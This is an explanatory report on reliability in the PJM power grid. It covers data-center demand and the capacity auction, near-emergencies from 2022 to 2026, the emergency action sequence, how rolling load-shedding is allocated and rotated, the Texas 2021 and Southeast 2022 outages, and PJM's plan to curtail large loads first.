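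PJM replied three days later that this was a "sweeping change" that FERC could not reasonably consider in an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction. It also said uncertainty about data centers was no different from the other forecasting uncertainties it handles. The advocates answered that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year began and had held earlier auctions with less notice.

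PJM has a good argument about timing, since sellers have prepared their offers around fixed rules. Its comparison with ordinary forecasting errors is weaker, because errors in forecasting demand from millions of households partly cancel out, while a few canceled data centers can change the forecast by thousands of megawatts.

But waiting only for a newer forecast might save customers very little. The requirement for 2029/2030 is about 158,700 megawatts, and it would drop to about 152,600 if the 2029 peak also fell by 6,600 megawatts. With the same supply as in July 2026, PJM would still be about 2% short, and the price would still reach the cap of $337.83 per megawatt-day.

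Removing data centers altogether would have a much larger effect. Taking out even the 17,071 megawatts in the forecast for 2027/2028 would leave PJM with about 4% more capacity than it needed, probably enough to bring the price down to the floor of $181.91. That lower price would reduce charges for the year by about $7.9 billion on the 138,318 megawatts PJM bought in the July auction, a figure that excludes utilities that supply themselves. But data centers that open by 2029 will use power whether or not PJM counts them, so the separate auction would have to buy enough capacity for them in time.

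The advocates' request was still before FERC on December 2, with the auction a week away.

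## Heat waves and cold snaps: how close PJM has come to blackouts

Since late 2022, PJM has come through a winter storm that disabled almost a quarter of its generating capacity, a record summer peak and an autumn emergency without ordering load-shedding. It came closest to doing so in December 2022, when too many plants failed, and on July 2, 2026, when demand reached a record and the power lines could barely carry enough electricity to the area around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia.

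The table compares the main events, in megawatts. The forecasts are seasonal unless marked otherwise, and some of the outage figures include planned maintenance.

| Event | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Plants out of service | Strongest measure PJM took | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 24, 2022 | – | about 133,600 | about 46,000 | Public appeal to use less power | – |
| June 23–24, 2025 | 154,000 | about 161,000 | about 5,000 more than expected | Nearly 4,000 of demand response | About 10,000 on June 23; 4,100 scheduled for June 24 |
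| January 29, 2026 | 145,700 | 140,049 | up to 24,273 | Level 1 alert, local demand response | About 16,500 before exports (estimate) |
| May 19, 2026 | – | 136,222 | – | Level 1 alert, local demand response | One major failure away from using backup generators |
| July 2, 2026 | about 156,800; 166,241 on the day | 162,713 | 18,363 | Level 2 alert, warning to data centers | About 6,500 above required reserves |
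| July 15, 2026 | – | 159,021 | up to 17,707 | Level 1 alert | Enough to keep exporting |
| October 13–14, 2026 | – | – | about 61,000, mostly planned | Demand response | – |

The alert levels come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids in the United States and Canada. At level 1, a grid operator has committed all its available supply and is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it can't meet expected demand without emergency measures. At level 3, power cuts are imminent or have begun.

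### Why cold and heat strain the grid differently

PJM's demand is highest in summer, but it has lost the most plants to breakdowns in winter.

In a heat wave, air conditioners push demand up until about 6 p.m. Meanwhile, gas turbines produce less, because hot air is thinner and each turbine draws in less of it. Solar panels help in the afternoon, but their output fades while homes are still hot. On July 2, 2026, plants other than wind and solar had to supply 148,990 megawatts when total demand peaked. The demand on those plants peaked later, at 153,498 megawatts, as solar output fell, according to *June Hot Weather Operations*, a review by one of PJM's dispatch managers (Dajewski, 2026).

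Winter demand peaks around breakfast and again in the evening, when solar panels produce little or nothing. Extreme cold can also stop many plants at once. Water freezes in pipes and instruments, and some plants cannot start below a certain temperature. Gas wells and processing equipment freeze too, just as homes need the most gas for heating. Local gas companies may then cut off power plants that have not paid for guaranteed delivery, and pipeline operators may require plants to take gas at a steady rate, so the plants can't easily raise their output for the morning peak. A long cold snap also drains the oil tanks some plants keep as a backup.

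### The December 2022 storm

PJM's main problem during Winter Storm Elliott was supply. Demand on December 24 was about 10,000 megawatts below PJM's winter record, but 24% of its generating capacity was unexpectedly offline at the worst point. Gas plants accounted for about 70% of the unplanned outages, Utility Dive reported. According to PJM (2023), outages peaked at 7 a.m., when people were getting up in freezing weather.

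PJM asked the public to use less electricity. Donnie Bielak, a PJM dispatch manager, said the power-plant outages were "unacceptably high and they occurred at the worst possible time" (Energy Connects, *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*).

Gas production in the Northeast had fallen by about 30%. Neighboring grids had little power to spare either. Power Magazine's *FERC, NERC Reveal Disturbing Details from Winter Storm Elliott Inquiry* reports that the storm caused 90,500 megawatts of additional unplanned outages across the eastern United States, compared with 61,800 in the storm that led to the Texas blackouts of 2021.

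The owners of about 750 plants and other resources faced penalties of $1.8 billion, or 83% of what those resources had earned from capacity that year. The penalties gave owners a strong reason to prepare better for the next storm, so the same plants might perform differently now than they did during Winter Storm Elliott.

### The June 2025 heat wave

PJM's demand peaked at about 161,000 megawatts on June 23, 2025, its highest level since 2011. Mark Christie, then chairman of FERC, said PJM had about 10,000 megawatts in reserve at that point, which he called "not at zero but tight", Energy Central reported.

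Supply looked tighter the next day. PJM had expected plant outages to fall by more than 4,000 megawatts overnight, but they rose by 1,200. Grid Status, a company that tracks electricity data, found in *Early Season Heat Stressed The Eastern Interconnection* that PJM had scheduled 165,200 megawatts of capacity for a forecast peak of 161,100, its smallest scheduled margin in years. Actual demand was about 3,000 megawatts below that forecast.

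Outages during the heat wave were about 5,000 megawatts higher than PJM had assumed in its summer outlook. PJM still kept its required reserves at all times, according to GridBeyond's *PJM outlines hot weather operations*, and used nearly 4,000 megawatts of demand response. Christie said the heat had pushed grid operators "close to the edge". His description fits the scheduled margin on June 24 better than the reserves PJM actually kept.

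### The January 2026 cold snap

Winter Storm Fern arrived on January 23, 2026, ten days after the newspaper warnings about blackouts. It brought snow and ice, followed by PJM's longest stretch of extreme cold since the 1990s. The storm brought down power lines and cut off more than a million homes and businesses across the country, but new power plants would not have prevented those outages.

On January 22, PJM forecast a peak of 147,347 megawatts for the following Tuesday, which would have broken its winter record by more than 3,000 megawatts. Actual demand that Tuesday morning was about 11,000 megawatts lower than forecast. The highest peak of the cold snap, 140,049 megawatts, came two days later. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the error partly to warmer weather than expected and partly to closed schools and government offices. PJM has to publish its forecast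 by 1 p.m. the day before, and many schools don't announce closures until that night.

#### Plants out of service

Up to 24,273 megawatts of plants were out of service, 13% of the total and about half the loss during Elliott. Gas supply held up much better than it did in Elliott, with Appalachian production falling by only about 5%. Local gas companies interrupted deliveries to 1,500 megawatts of plants. PJM credits gas producers' winter preparations since Elliott, but the weather was also easier. The lowest average temperature was 6°F, close to Elliott's 4°F, but with wind chill it was 0°F, compared with −7°F during Elliott.

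*Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* (Goggin, 2026) found that fossil fuel plants accounted for most of the outages, while wind and solar did well. Goggin works for the consulting firm Grid Strategies.

PJM had to make costly decisions before it knew how cold it would be. Gas for the weekend trades as a package, so PJM had to choose by 9 a.m. on Friday which gas plants it would need through Tuesday morning. For January 24 to February 1, it owed plants about $800 million on top of their sales revenue, to cover the cost of running as PJM had asked and the income they gave up. Almost all of that money went to gas plants. PJM also told the operators of about 90 oil-fired turbines, totaling 5,000 megawatts, to save their fuel for an emergency.

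#### The margin

PJM never came near region-wide load-shedding. It called demand response for several hours on January 25, but only around Baltimore, Washington and Dominion's territory, because transmission lines couldn't carry enough power there. It also sold up to 3,000 megawatts of emergency power to MISO, its neighbor to the west.

PJM had expected 180,800 megawatts of capacity that winter, PJM Inside Lines reported. Subtracting the outages leaves about 156,500, or 16,500 more than the highest demand. If demand had reached the forecast of 147,347, only about 9,200 would have remained. PJM wants to keep 6,800 of that in reserve, so it would probably have had to cut exports or use demand response across the whole region.

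A stress scenario from before the winter supports this. Patel (2025) presented PJM's calculation for a day with demand of 150,300 megawatts, little wind and no sun. It assumed 15,900 megawatts of outages and another 4,700 lost through a major gas failure. After using 7,700 megawatts of demand response, PJM would have had only 2,800 megawatts to spare. Actual outages in January were about 3,700 megawatts higher than the scenario's outages and gas losses combined. The cold snap didn't become a serious emergency, more because demand was low than because the plants performed well.

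### The order to use data centers' backup generators

Most data centers have diesel generators that keep the computers running if the grid fails. When a data center switches to them during a shortage, it stops drawing power from the grid. A 100-megawatt data center that switches over helps other customers as much as another 100 megawatts of power plants would.

On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered grid operators the authority to use customers' backup generators. PJM applied four days later. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) asked for permission to direct the use of these generators, together with transmission owners, if needed to avoid or limit a level 3 alert.

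The Department of Energy agreed the same day. Its order covered data centers and other large customers through January 31, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM could use the generators only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 alert.

PJM did not use the authority in January. It said it expected to manage without it but wanted "every tool at our disposal". By mid-October the department had issued nine such orders in 2026, but as of November PJM had never told a data center to switch.

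#### What air permits normally allow

Diesel generators without modern pollution controls emit far more pollution per unit of electricity than most power plants, so regulators restrict when they can run. Federal rules generally let an emergency generator run as long as necessary when its site has lost grid power, but limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year. State permits can be stricter. A shortage elsewhere on the grid does not normally count as an emergency at a data center that still has power.

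Some backup generators already take part in demand response. Their permits let them run only after PJM declares a level 2 alert, according to Baker's *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (2026).

PJM did use a separate order, issued on January 25, that let power plants exceed their permit limits. Thirty-nine generating units, with a combined capacity of about 5,200 megawatts, ran past their limits for a total of 1,035 hours. On February 5, the department clarified that hours and emissions under the January orders would not count toward the limits in the units' environmental permits, according to PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2026). Otherwise, a plant that ran under the orders in January might have used up hours it needed later in the year.

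Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that the backup generator order put reliability ahead of air pollution rules and could have exposed nearby communities to dangerous emissions. PJM has not used the authority, so nobody knows how much it would reduce demand on the grid. Data center demand in PJM was about 11,000 megawatts in October 2026, so switching every data center to backup generators could save at most that much. The actual savings would be lower because some generators would fail to start and some sites may not have enough of them.

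### The 2026 heat waves

The first emergency of the warm season came on May 19. Demand reached 136,222 megawatts, far below a summer peak, but many plants and lines were out for maintenance. PJM used about 710 megawatts of demand response around Baltimore, Washington and Dominion's territory, and another 110 around Columbus, Ohio. If one large plant or line serving the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion area had failed, PJM would have had to order data centers onto their backup generators, according to *Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026).

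#### July 2

The heat wave that began in late June was worse. The region's average temperature peaked at a record 97°F on July 2. Breakdowns and other outages had taken 18,363 megawatts of generating capacity offline, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800.

The emergency log from PJM (2026) shows how quickly the situation tightened that day:

- **11:30 a.m.** PJM begins calling demand response, starting with customers who need two hours' notice.
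- **5:00 p.m.** It declares a level 2 alert and calls the remaining demand response, including customers' backup generators.
- **5:18 p.m.** It declares a generation emergency in its mid-Atlantic and southern areas.
- **5:32 p.m.** It warns large loads in those areas that they may have to switch to backup generators.
- **5:36 p.m.** It orders every available plant around Baltimore, Washington and Dominion's territory to full output.
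- **5:55 p.m.** Demand peaks at 162,713 megawatts.
- **8:20 p.m.** The warning to large loads ends.

Data centers have 15 minutes to switch once PJM follows such a warning with an order, according to Hanson's *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*. Hanson writes for ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in most of PJM's region on NERC's behalf. PJM issued a second warning on July 3, for Dominion's territory only.

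PJM estimates that, without demand response, demand would have reached 168,158 megawatts, above its 2006 record of 165,563. PJM also cut exports, and for part of July 3 and 4 it imported more power than it exported.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association calculated in *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) that PJM had about 6,500 megawatts more in reserve than it needed during the hottest hours that day, and accused PJM of exaggerating the crisis. The association represents large electricity users who want lower prices, but its figure is plausible. PJM's most urgent measures that evening were for one part of the grid, and the region as a whole could have had plenty in reserve while the lines into that part were full.

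Grid Status' *By The Thermostat's Red Glare* found that full power lines often raised the price at one data center site in Northern Virginia to more than $500 per megawatt-hour above the average for Dominion's territory during the day, and more than $1,000 above it in the evening.

PJM had the 6,500 megawatts left after calling on about 6,100 megawatts of demand response. Without that demand response, PJM would have had little more than its required reserves. This comparison is rough because the 6,100 megawatts is what demand response companies expected to deliver, not a measured reduction.

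In *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*, Storrow (2026) reports that Christie said he wanted to "praise PJM" for meeting a tremendous challenge. But Christie also noted that data centers had asked Dominion for a total of 70,000 megawatts, and said PJM could come nowhere near serving that much additional demand. Demand is rising, as he warned, but developers will not build most of those projects.

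#### Mid-July

Demand reached 159,021 megawatts on July 15, during a second heat wave. Outages were again well above normal, but PJM declared only a level 1 alert and kept sending about 6,000 megawatts to MISO, which was under more strain. Dajewski (2026) reports in *July Hot Weather Operations* that smoke from wildfires in Canada and Minnesota happened to keep the region 2 to 7 degrees cooler than forecast over the following days. The smoke also reduced solar output, but lower air conditioning use helped PJM.

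### An emergency in mild weather

By October, the heat had mostly gone, and owners were shutting down plants for maintenance before winter. On October 13 and 14, about 61,000 megawatts were out of service, including about 15,000 in unplanned outages, which left PJM with 66% of its capacity. The weather was unusually warm but not extreme, and PJM still had to call on demand response both days, according to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026).

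PJM had already persuaded plant owners to bring back about 10,000 megawatts from maintenance. David Souder, who directs its system operations, warned that canceling more maintenance to reduce the risk in October could leave plants unprepared for winter.

Data centers' steady year-round demand makes this harder. Spring and autumn used to give PJM a long period of low demand for repairs. PJM has also used demand response more often, on 15 days in 2025 and 2026 compared with eight days in the ten years before. Some of the increase reflects local bottlenecks and lines that were out for construction, rather than a shortage of plants.

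### What the official assessments expect

Most assessments of the next few months are fairly reassuring. In its winter assessment, published on November 18, 2026, NERC found the grid in better condition than a year earlier. It warned of possible shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England if extreme weather coincided with problems on pipelines or power lines (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). NERC also did not include PJM among the three areas it placed at elevated risk in its summer 2026 assessment (Energy Central, 2026).

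ReliabilityFirst rated PJM's risk for summer 2026 as normal, even with unusually high demand or outages, but thought PJM was more likely to need demand response in extreme heat. The July heat wave confirmed this when demand, before reductions from demand response, came within 1,000 megawatts of the level that ReliabilityFirst expected PJM to exceed in only one summer in ten.

ReliabilityFirst had estimated a less than 1% chance that PJM would lose 39,500 megawatts of generating capacity during the previous winter and be unable to meet forecast demand. Winter Storm Elliott had forced about 46,000 megawatts offline three years earlier, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that plant owners have fixed most of what went wrong.

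PJM's outlook for winter 2026–27 shows what would happen if they have not. PJM expects 182,426 megawatts of capacity and a peak of about 147,500, and finds that it could serve up to 152,200 with demand response. But another loss of 46,000 megawatts would leave about 136,400, or 11,100 less than the expected peak. Demand response on the scale PJM counted on a year earlier would cover 7,700 of that. To avoid cutting power, PJM would then need at least 3,400 megawatts from neighbors or backup generators, even if it kept nothing in reserve. PJM acknowledges in PJM Inside Lines that outages on that scale "could leave the system vulnerable".

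NERC is much more worried about the years after that. Its long-term assessment came out on January 29, 2026, the day PJM's demand peaked in the cold snap. NERC found that 13 of 23 North American areas faced elevated or high risk over the next five years. The Institute for Energy Research lists PJM among those that could be at high risk by 2030. According to Power Magazine, an area is at high risk if it misses its reserve target or exceeds limits on expected shortfalls, roughly the one-in-ten standard. An area at elevated risk would probably run short only in more extreme conditions.

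The long-term assessment used industry projections from mid-2025, before PJM lowered its demand forecast. Its rating for PJM also adds little information beyond the auction results, since missing a reserve target is enough for an area to be rated high risk.

### Applying the record to 2027 and later

Four years without load-shedding is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the true risk had been twice PJM's standard of one day in ten years, PJM would have had about a 45% chance of avoiding a shortfall for four years, assuming shortfalls occur independently.

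All of these events also came before the capacity shortfalls that begin in June 2027. During the July 2026 heat wave, PJM's reserve margin for the year was 18.9%, almost exactly on target. The margin for 2028/2029 is 14.7%, which amounts to about 7,000 megawatts fewer plants at that year's forecast peak. About 10% of plants were out of service on July 2, so those 7,000 megawatts would have supplied about 6,300 that day. Without them, PJM would have lost nearly all of the 6,500 megawatts it had above its required reserves. It would still have had those reserves and the data centers' backup generators, but one more large breakdown could have forced it to start using them.

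The utilities' autumn forecast cuts could restore most of the difference. Changes in plant reliability matter even more. Outages at the worst point of Fern were about 22,000 megawatts lower than at the worst point of Elliott, a drop more than three times the shortfall in the July 2026 auction. Some of that improvement came from milder conditions and the rest from better preparation. PJM won't know how much it can rely on the preparation until another storm as severe as Elliott hits.

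## How rolling load-shedding would be carried out

If PJM ran short of power, its dispatchers would decide how many megawatts to cut and in which zones, which are roughly the territories of individual utilities. The utilities would then decide which customers to disconnect. In a moderate shortage, most affected households would lose power for an hour or less, because utilities can move the outage from one neighborhood to the next. In a very large shortage, like the one in Texas in February 2021, utilities would run out of neighborhoods to switch between, and some homes would stay without power for days.

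### The emergency sequence

PJM issues three kinds of notice: alerts, warnings and actions. Alerts come before the day of an expected problem, so that plant owners can prepare. Warnings come on the day itself, usually before an action, which is an instruction that the recipient must carry out immediately. PJM's 2025 training presentation for members lists four alerts, three warnings and seven actions.

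PJM uses the alerts to tell owners of slow-starting plants to get ready, and to warn everyone that it may need maximum output, demand response, reserves or a voltage reduction the next day. The last warning before power cuts is the manual load dump warning, which gives utilities time to prepare their lists of circuits.

The table lists the actions in roughly the order PJM would take them. The alert levels come from PJM's fact sheet *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* and use the national scale, on which level 3 means power cuts are imminent or under way.

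| Action | What happens | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emergency demand response | Most customers who are paid to cut their use do so | 1 |
| Emergency demand response | The remaining paid customers cut their use, including some who switch to backup generators | 2 |
| Maximum generation | Plants run above their normal limits | 2 |
| Voluntary demand response | Customers with no capacity commitment can cut their use for payment | 2 |
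| Deploy all resources | Every available plant and demand response customer in an area responds at once | 2 |
| Non-essential building load | Utilities and plant owners switch off what they can in their own buildings | 2 or 3 |
| Backup generation | Data centers and other large users switch to their own generators, if a federal order allows it | 3 |
| Voltage reduction | Utilities lower the voltage they deliver | 3 |
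| Manual load dump | Utilities disconnect customers | 3 |

Demand response, in which customers reduce their electricity use when PJM calls for it, is the largest step before power cuts. The companies that manage it expected to reduce demand by about 5,000 megawatts on July 3, 2026, according to PJM's *July Hot Weather and Load Management Events* (2026). Customers usually get some notice, but on the evening of July 2, those around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's territory had to cut their use immediately and keep it down until 8:30 p.m. PJM called pre-emergency demand response four times that month and emergency demand response twice (PJM, 2026).

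PJM also recommends that utilities ask customers to save power when it issues certain emergency notices. PJM itself appeals to the public 12 to 15 hours ahead if it expects to lower the voltage, and again if it lowers the voltage or orders power cuts. A household that hears such an appeal has good reason to charge phones and check on elderly neighbors, although most appeals are not followed by outages.

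Voltage reduction is the last step before utilities disconnect customers. Utilities lower the voltage by 5%, which makes electric heaters and older light bulbs use less power. Most customers would not notice. PJM practiced this across its region at 3 p.m. on August 20, 2026 (PJM, 2026). The savings are modest because many modern devices draw more current when the voltage falls to keep their power use the same. Computer power supplies work this way, so voltage reduction probably becomes less effective as data centers make up more of the demand.

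PJM orders a manual load dump only when it has tried everything else and still cannot meet demand or protect a critically overloaded line. Each utility must disconnect at least as much demand as PJM orders and keep that amount off until PJM cancels the order. PJM also informs FERC, the Department of Energy, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the press.

### How PJM divides the cut

When the whole region is short of power, PJM looks at each zone's position rather than simply giving every utility the same percentage to cut. Its control-room software first calculates each zone's energy position by comparing the power the zone is producing and has scheduled from elsewhere with the power its customers are using. The software then compares the energy position with the zone's capacity position from the auction. A zone counts as short if its energy position is worse than its capacity position.

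A simplified example with three zones shows how this works. Zone A has more power plants than it needs and should be able to send out 1,500 megawatts. Zone B relies on 2,000 megawatts of capacity in other zones, and Zone C should be able to send out 1,000. Then some of A's plants break down, and demand in B is higher than expected:

| Zone | Expected position | Actual position | Difference | Share of a 600 MW cut |
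|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sends out 1,500 MW | Sends out 500 MW | 1,000 MW short | 400 MW |
| B | Needs 2,000 MW | Needs 2,500 MW | 500 MW short | 200 MW |
| C | Sends out 1,000 MW | Sends out 1,400 MW | 400 MW better | 0 |

Zones A and C together can send out 1,900 megawatts, and Zone B needs 2,500, so the region is 600 megawatts short. The last column assumes that PJM divides the cut in proportion to each zone's shortage. Zone A takes the largest cut even though it still produces more than its own customers use. PJM also says in its presentation that a zone can have more generation than demand and still be short. Zone B isn't penalized for having few plants, because its customers have paid for capacity elsewhere.

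Zone C is spared because PJM's operating agreement prohibits PJM from ordering a load dump in one zone solely to address a capacity deficiency in another. The rule protects customers whose suppliers arranged enough capacity. Without it, a utility would have less reason to arrange that capacity.

The method works less well for the kind of shortage PJM now expects. It can identify a zone where plants have failed or demand has exceeded expectations. But if the auction bought too little capacity for the whole region, the shortfall can't be attributed to any one zone. A zone where data centers caused most of the growth in demand might appear no shorter of capacity than a zone where demand has been flat. In January 2026, PJM's board said it would explore basing cuts on how much each area had contributed to the shortfall in the reserve margin, which suggests it saw the same problem.

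If the software finds the mid-Atlantic part of the grid short of power, the utilities there then divide the cut among themselves using a fixed table in PJM's emergency manual.

#### When power lines are the problem

PJM can also order power cuts because a line or transformer is overloaded, even if the region has plenty of power plants. The cuts then have to be made where they will relieve the overloaded equipment, regardless of who is short of capacity. For a major overload that could black out a large area, PJM calculates the total cut and utilities divide it using another set of tables. For a local overload, PJM sends the utility a report showing how much each point on the network affects the overloaded equipment, and the utility uses it to choose which circuits to disconnect.

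PJM sometimes has to consider cutting power before any equipment has failed. If its engineers find that losing one line would push another more than 15% above its highest emergency limit, they simulate losing the second line too, and up to five pieces of equipment in all. If the simulated failures keep spreading, PJM may cut power to avoid an uncontrolled blackout. On July 2, 2026, when power lines loaded to their limits restricted supply to the area around Baltimore, Washington and Northern Virginia, any power cuts would probably have been concentrated there.

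### What the utility does

A utility usually cuts power one circuit at a time. A circuit is a line that runs from a neighborhood substation and typically serves several hundred to a few thousand customers. An operator opens a switch by remote control, and everyone on the circuit loses power at once.

Utilities prepare their lists of circuits well in advance. They normally leave out circuits that supply hospitals, police and fire stations, emergency call centers, and water and sewage plants. The equipment that keeps gas flowing to power plants should also be exempt. Because utilities shut off whole circuits, a house that shares one with a hospital keeps its power too.

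Utilities also exclude some circuits from manual cuts to keep them available for automatic load-shedding. Relays disconnect these circuits within a fraction of a second if the grid's frequency drops too far, faster than any operator can act. Circuits that an operator has already switched off can't provide this protection.

The utility rotates outages among the remaining circuits. It disconnects enough of them to meet PJM's order and keeps them off for a set time, often 15 minutes to an hour. It then disconnects a second group before restoring the first, because PJM's order sets the total demand that must stay off.

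Restoring power is harder than cutting it, especially in winter. After an hour without heat, nearly every furnace and heater on the circuit starts at once, and the circuit draws more power than it did before the outage. Operators may have to restore the circuit in sections or cut power to more customers elsewhere. If a switch doesn't close, the utility has to send out a crew, and an outage planned for 30 minutes can last for hours.

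A large data center is usually outside this rotation because it tends to have its own substation and high-voltage lines, which stay on when the utility disconnects neighborhood circuits. To cut a data center's power, the utility has to disconnect those lines or tell the company to reduce its use, and it needs a plan and usually an agreement to do either.

### How long each customer would be off

The average time each customer in the rotation loses power depends on three numbers:

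hours off per customer = duration × (megawatts cut ÷ megawatts eligible for rotation)

Suppose PJM orders a utility to cut 600 megawatts for five hours, and the utility has 6,000 megawatts of eligible circuits. The utility could divide the circuits into ten groups of 600 megawatts and turn off each group in turn for 30 minutes (5 hours × 600 ÷ 6,000). At any moment, one eligible customer in ten would have no power.

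The outages get longer as the eligible pool shrinks, even though the shortage is the same size:

| Megawatts eligible | Share of them off at any moment | Hours off per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 20% | 1 |
| 1,200 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 600 | 100% | 5 |

In the last row, the utility can no longer rotate outages because it needs every eligible circuit off for the whole five hours. If PJM ordered a larger cut, the utility would have to start disconnecting hospitals and other protected users.

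A utility may have fewer circuits to rotate because a storm has already knocked some out or because some lack remote switches. Each exemption it grants also leaves fewer customers to share the outages, which makes the outages longer for everyone else.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long customers could lose power in a severe winter shortage in PJM. If plants failed next winter on the scale of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM would be at least 3,400 megawatts short after using demand response, assuming no help from neighbors or backup generators. If the shortage lasted four hours and half of the expected 147,500-megawatt peak was eligible for rotation, eligible customers would lose power for an average of about 11 minutes. But PJM would divide the cut among the zones that were short, and if those zones had only 15,000 megawatts of eligible circuits, the average would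 be about 54 minutes. A cold spell could also bring several such shortages, one at each morning and evening peak.

### Texas in 2021 and the Southeast in 2022

Texas had the worst recent failure to rotate outages in the United States. In the early hours of February 15, 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power plants while people were heating their homes. The grid's frequency fell so low that many more plants were less than five minutes from disconnecting. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered utilities to cut power, which prevented a collapse of the whole Texas grid that could have taken weeks to repair.

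At the worst point, utilities had to keep about 20,000 megawatts of demand disconnected, more than a quarter of what ERCOT estimated customers would otherwise have used. The order to cut power lasted nearly three days. An inquiry by FERC and NERC found that an average of about 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two of those days.

Utilities had told customers to expect short outages. But after setting aside critical circuits and those reserved for automatic load-shedding, several had almost no circuits left to rotate. Some neighborhoods were without power for days, while others nearby, on protected circuits, never lost it. The outages affected more than 4.5 million people. Some utilities also cut power to gas wells and processing plants that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants and made the power shortage worse.

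The Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the storm. About two-thirds were from exposure to the cold, and 19 were from carbon monoxide poisoning. Many of the victims died in homes without heat, but the power cuts did not cause all the deaths, since the storm also made roads dangerous.

The December 2022 outages in the Southeast were much smaller. During Winter Storm Elliott, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that serves Tennessee and parts of neighboring states, ordered power cuts for the first time in its history. They lasted a little over two hours on December 23 and almost six the next day, when they reached about 10% of demand. If half of demand was eligible for rotation, a 10% cut for the full six hours would have left each eligible customer without power for a little over an hour.

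Duke Energy, the main utility in the Carolinas, cut power to about 500,000 customers on the morning of December 24. It had planned outages of 15 to 30 minutes, but the software that was supposed to restore each group failed. Operators had to restore power partly by hand, and some customers waited for hours. Utilities across the Southeast cut about 5,400 megawatts in all, according to FERC and NERC.

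Unlike Texas, whose grid has only a few small links to its neighbors, PJM can import thousands of megawatts if neighboring grids have power to spare. They had little to spare during Elliott, though, and PJM would be likely to need imports during a storm that covers most of the eastern United States. Even so, PJM would have to lose far more plants than it did in 2022 before it faced a cut as large as the one in Texas, relative to demand, so the Southeast is a more realistic guide to a first shortage in PJM.

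### When PJM last ordered rotating outages

PJM appears to have last ordered rotating outages for lack of supply on January 19, 1994. Extreme cold had raised demand to a winter record, while frozen coal and equipment failures had shut down power plants. Utilities from New Jersey to Washington, D.C., cut power to groups of customers in turn, and the federal government closed its Washington offices to save electricity.

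PJM was still a power pool then and covered a much smaller area. Northern Illinois, Dominion's territory in Virginia and most of the Ohio part of the grid joined at least ten years later. Few people who now run PJM or its utilities have carried out a rotation across a large area in a real emergency. They practice in drills, but problems like Duke's software failure may appear only when a utility disconnects and restores real customers.

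PJM has ordered local cuts since then because of overloaded lines, including small ones in parts of four states during a September 2013 heat wave. In June 2022, a storm damaged high-voltage lines around Columbus, Ohio, just before hot weather arrived. PJM told the local utility, AEP Ohio, to cut demand so that the remaining lines would not overload, and more than 200,000 customers lost power. More power plants elsewhere in PJM would not have helped them. Only cutting power to circuits in certain places could relieve the lines, so the utility couldn't rotate the outages around the city, and some customers had no air conditioning for more than a day.

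### What an outage does to a household

A half-hour outage is a nuisance for most people. Lights, internet and traffic signals fail, and anyone in an elevator may be stuck. The outage is dangerous for people who depend on an oxygen concentrator or another medical device without a battery. Utilities keep lists of these customers and may warn them, but usually don't exempt their homes from rotation, because they would have to exempt the whole circuit.

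The danger grows with the length of the outage. Most gas furnaces stop when the power goes out because their fans and controls need electricity. In severe cold, a well-insulated house stays tolerable for several hours, but a drafty one can become dangerously cold overnight, and its pipes may freeze and burst. People who try to keep warm by running a car in the garage or using a grill or portable generator indoors risk carbon monoxide poisoning.

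In a heat wave, outages would be most likely in the late afternoon and evening, when homes are hottest. Upper floors of apartment buildings heat up quickly without air conditioning, and their residents may also lose elevators and water pressure. Older people and those with heart disease are most at risk. Food in a closed refrigerator stays safe for about four hours, so spoilage is mainly a problem when an outage isn't rotated to other customers within that time.

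Rotation matters because the harm from an outage grows faster than its length. Ten households that each lose heat for half an hour will almost certainly be fine, but one household that loses heat for five hours on a freezing night and five more the next night may not be.

### Who would be cut first

Under current rules, demand response customers cut their use first. If PJM still has to order a load dump, each utility follows its own priorities. No PJM rule requires utilities to cut off data centers before homes, so a family could lose power while a new data center nearby kept running.

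#### The January 2026 plan

PJM's board tried to change this in its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*, published on January 16, 2026. The plan, known as connect and manage, would let loads of 50 megawatts or more connect before there was enough supply for them. If the companies serving those loads had not brought enough new capacity, PJM could require cuts to the added demand before calling on demand response.

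The board gave two reasons for making these cuts so early in the sequence. Customers might stop signing up for demand response if growing data center demand led PJM to use it much more often. The threat of being cut first would also encourage data center companies to find their own supply. The board thought it reasonable for data centers to run on backup generators, or use less power, for a few hours a year to prevent a larger outage for households.

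But PJM deals with utilities and retail suppliers and has no authority over their customers. It would decide how many megawatts each area had to cut, and the states and utilities would choose who was affected, so a state could in principle meet its share by cutting other customers. The plan built on proposals from state legislators, the Natural Resources Defense Council and state consumer advocates. The board wanted the new rules in place by the end of 2026.

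#### The August filing

PJM's board revised the plan in a second letter on July 27, also titled *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). It changed the plan's name from "connect and manage" to "Interim Resource Adequacy Service" because the plan covered the service large loads would receive, not whether they could connect. The rules would start on June 1, 2027, the first day of the first delivery year for which PJM's auction fell short.

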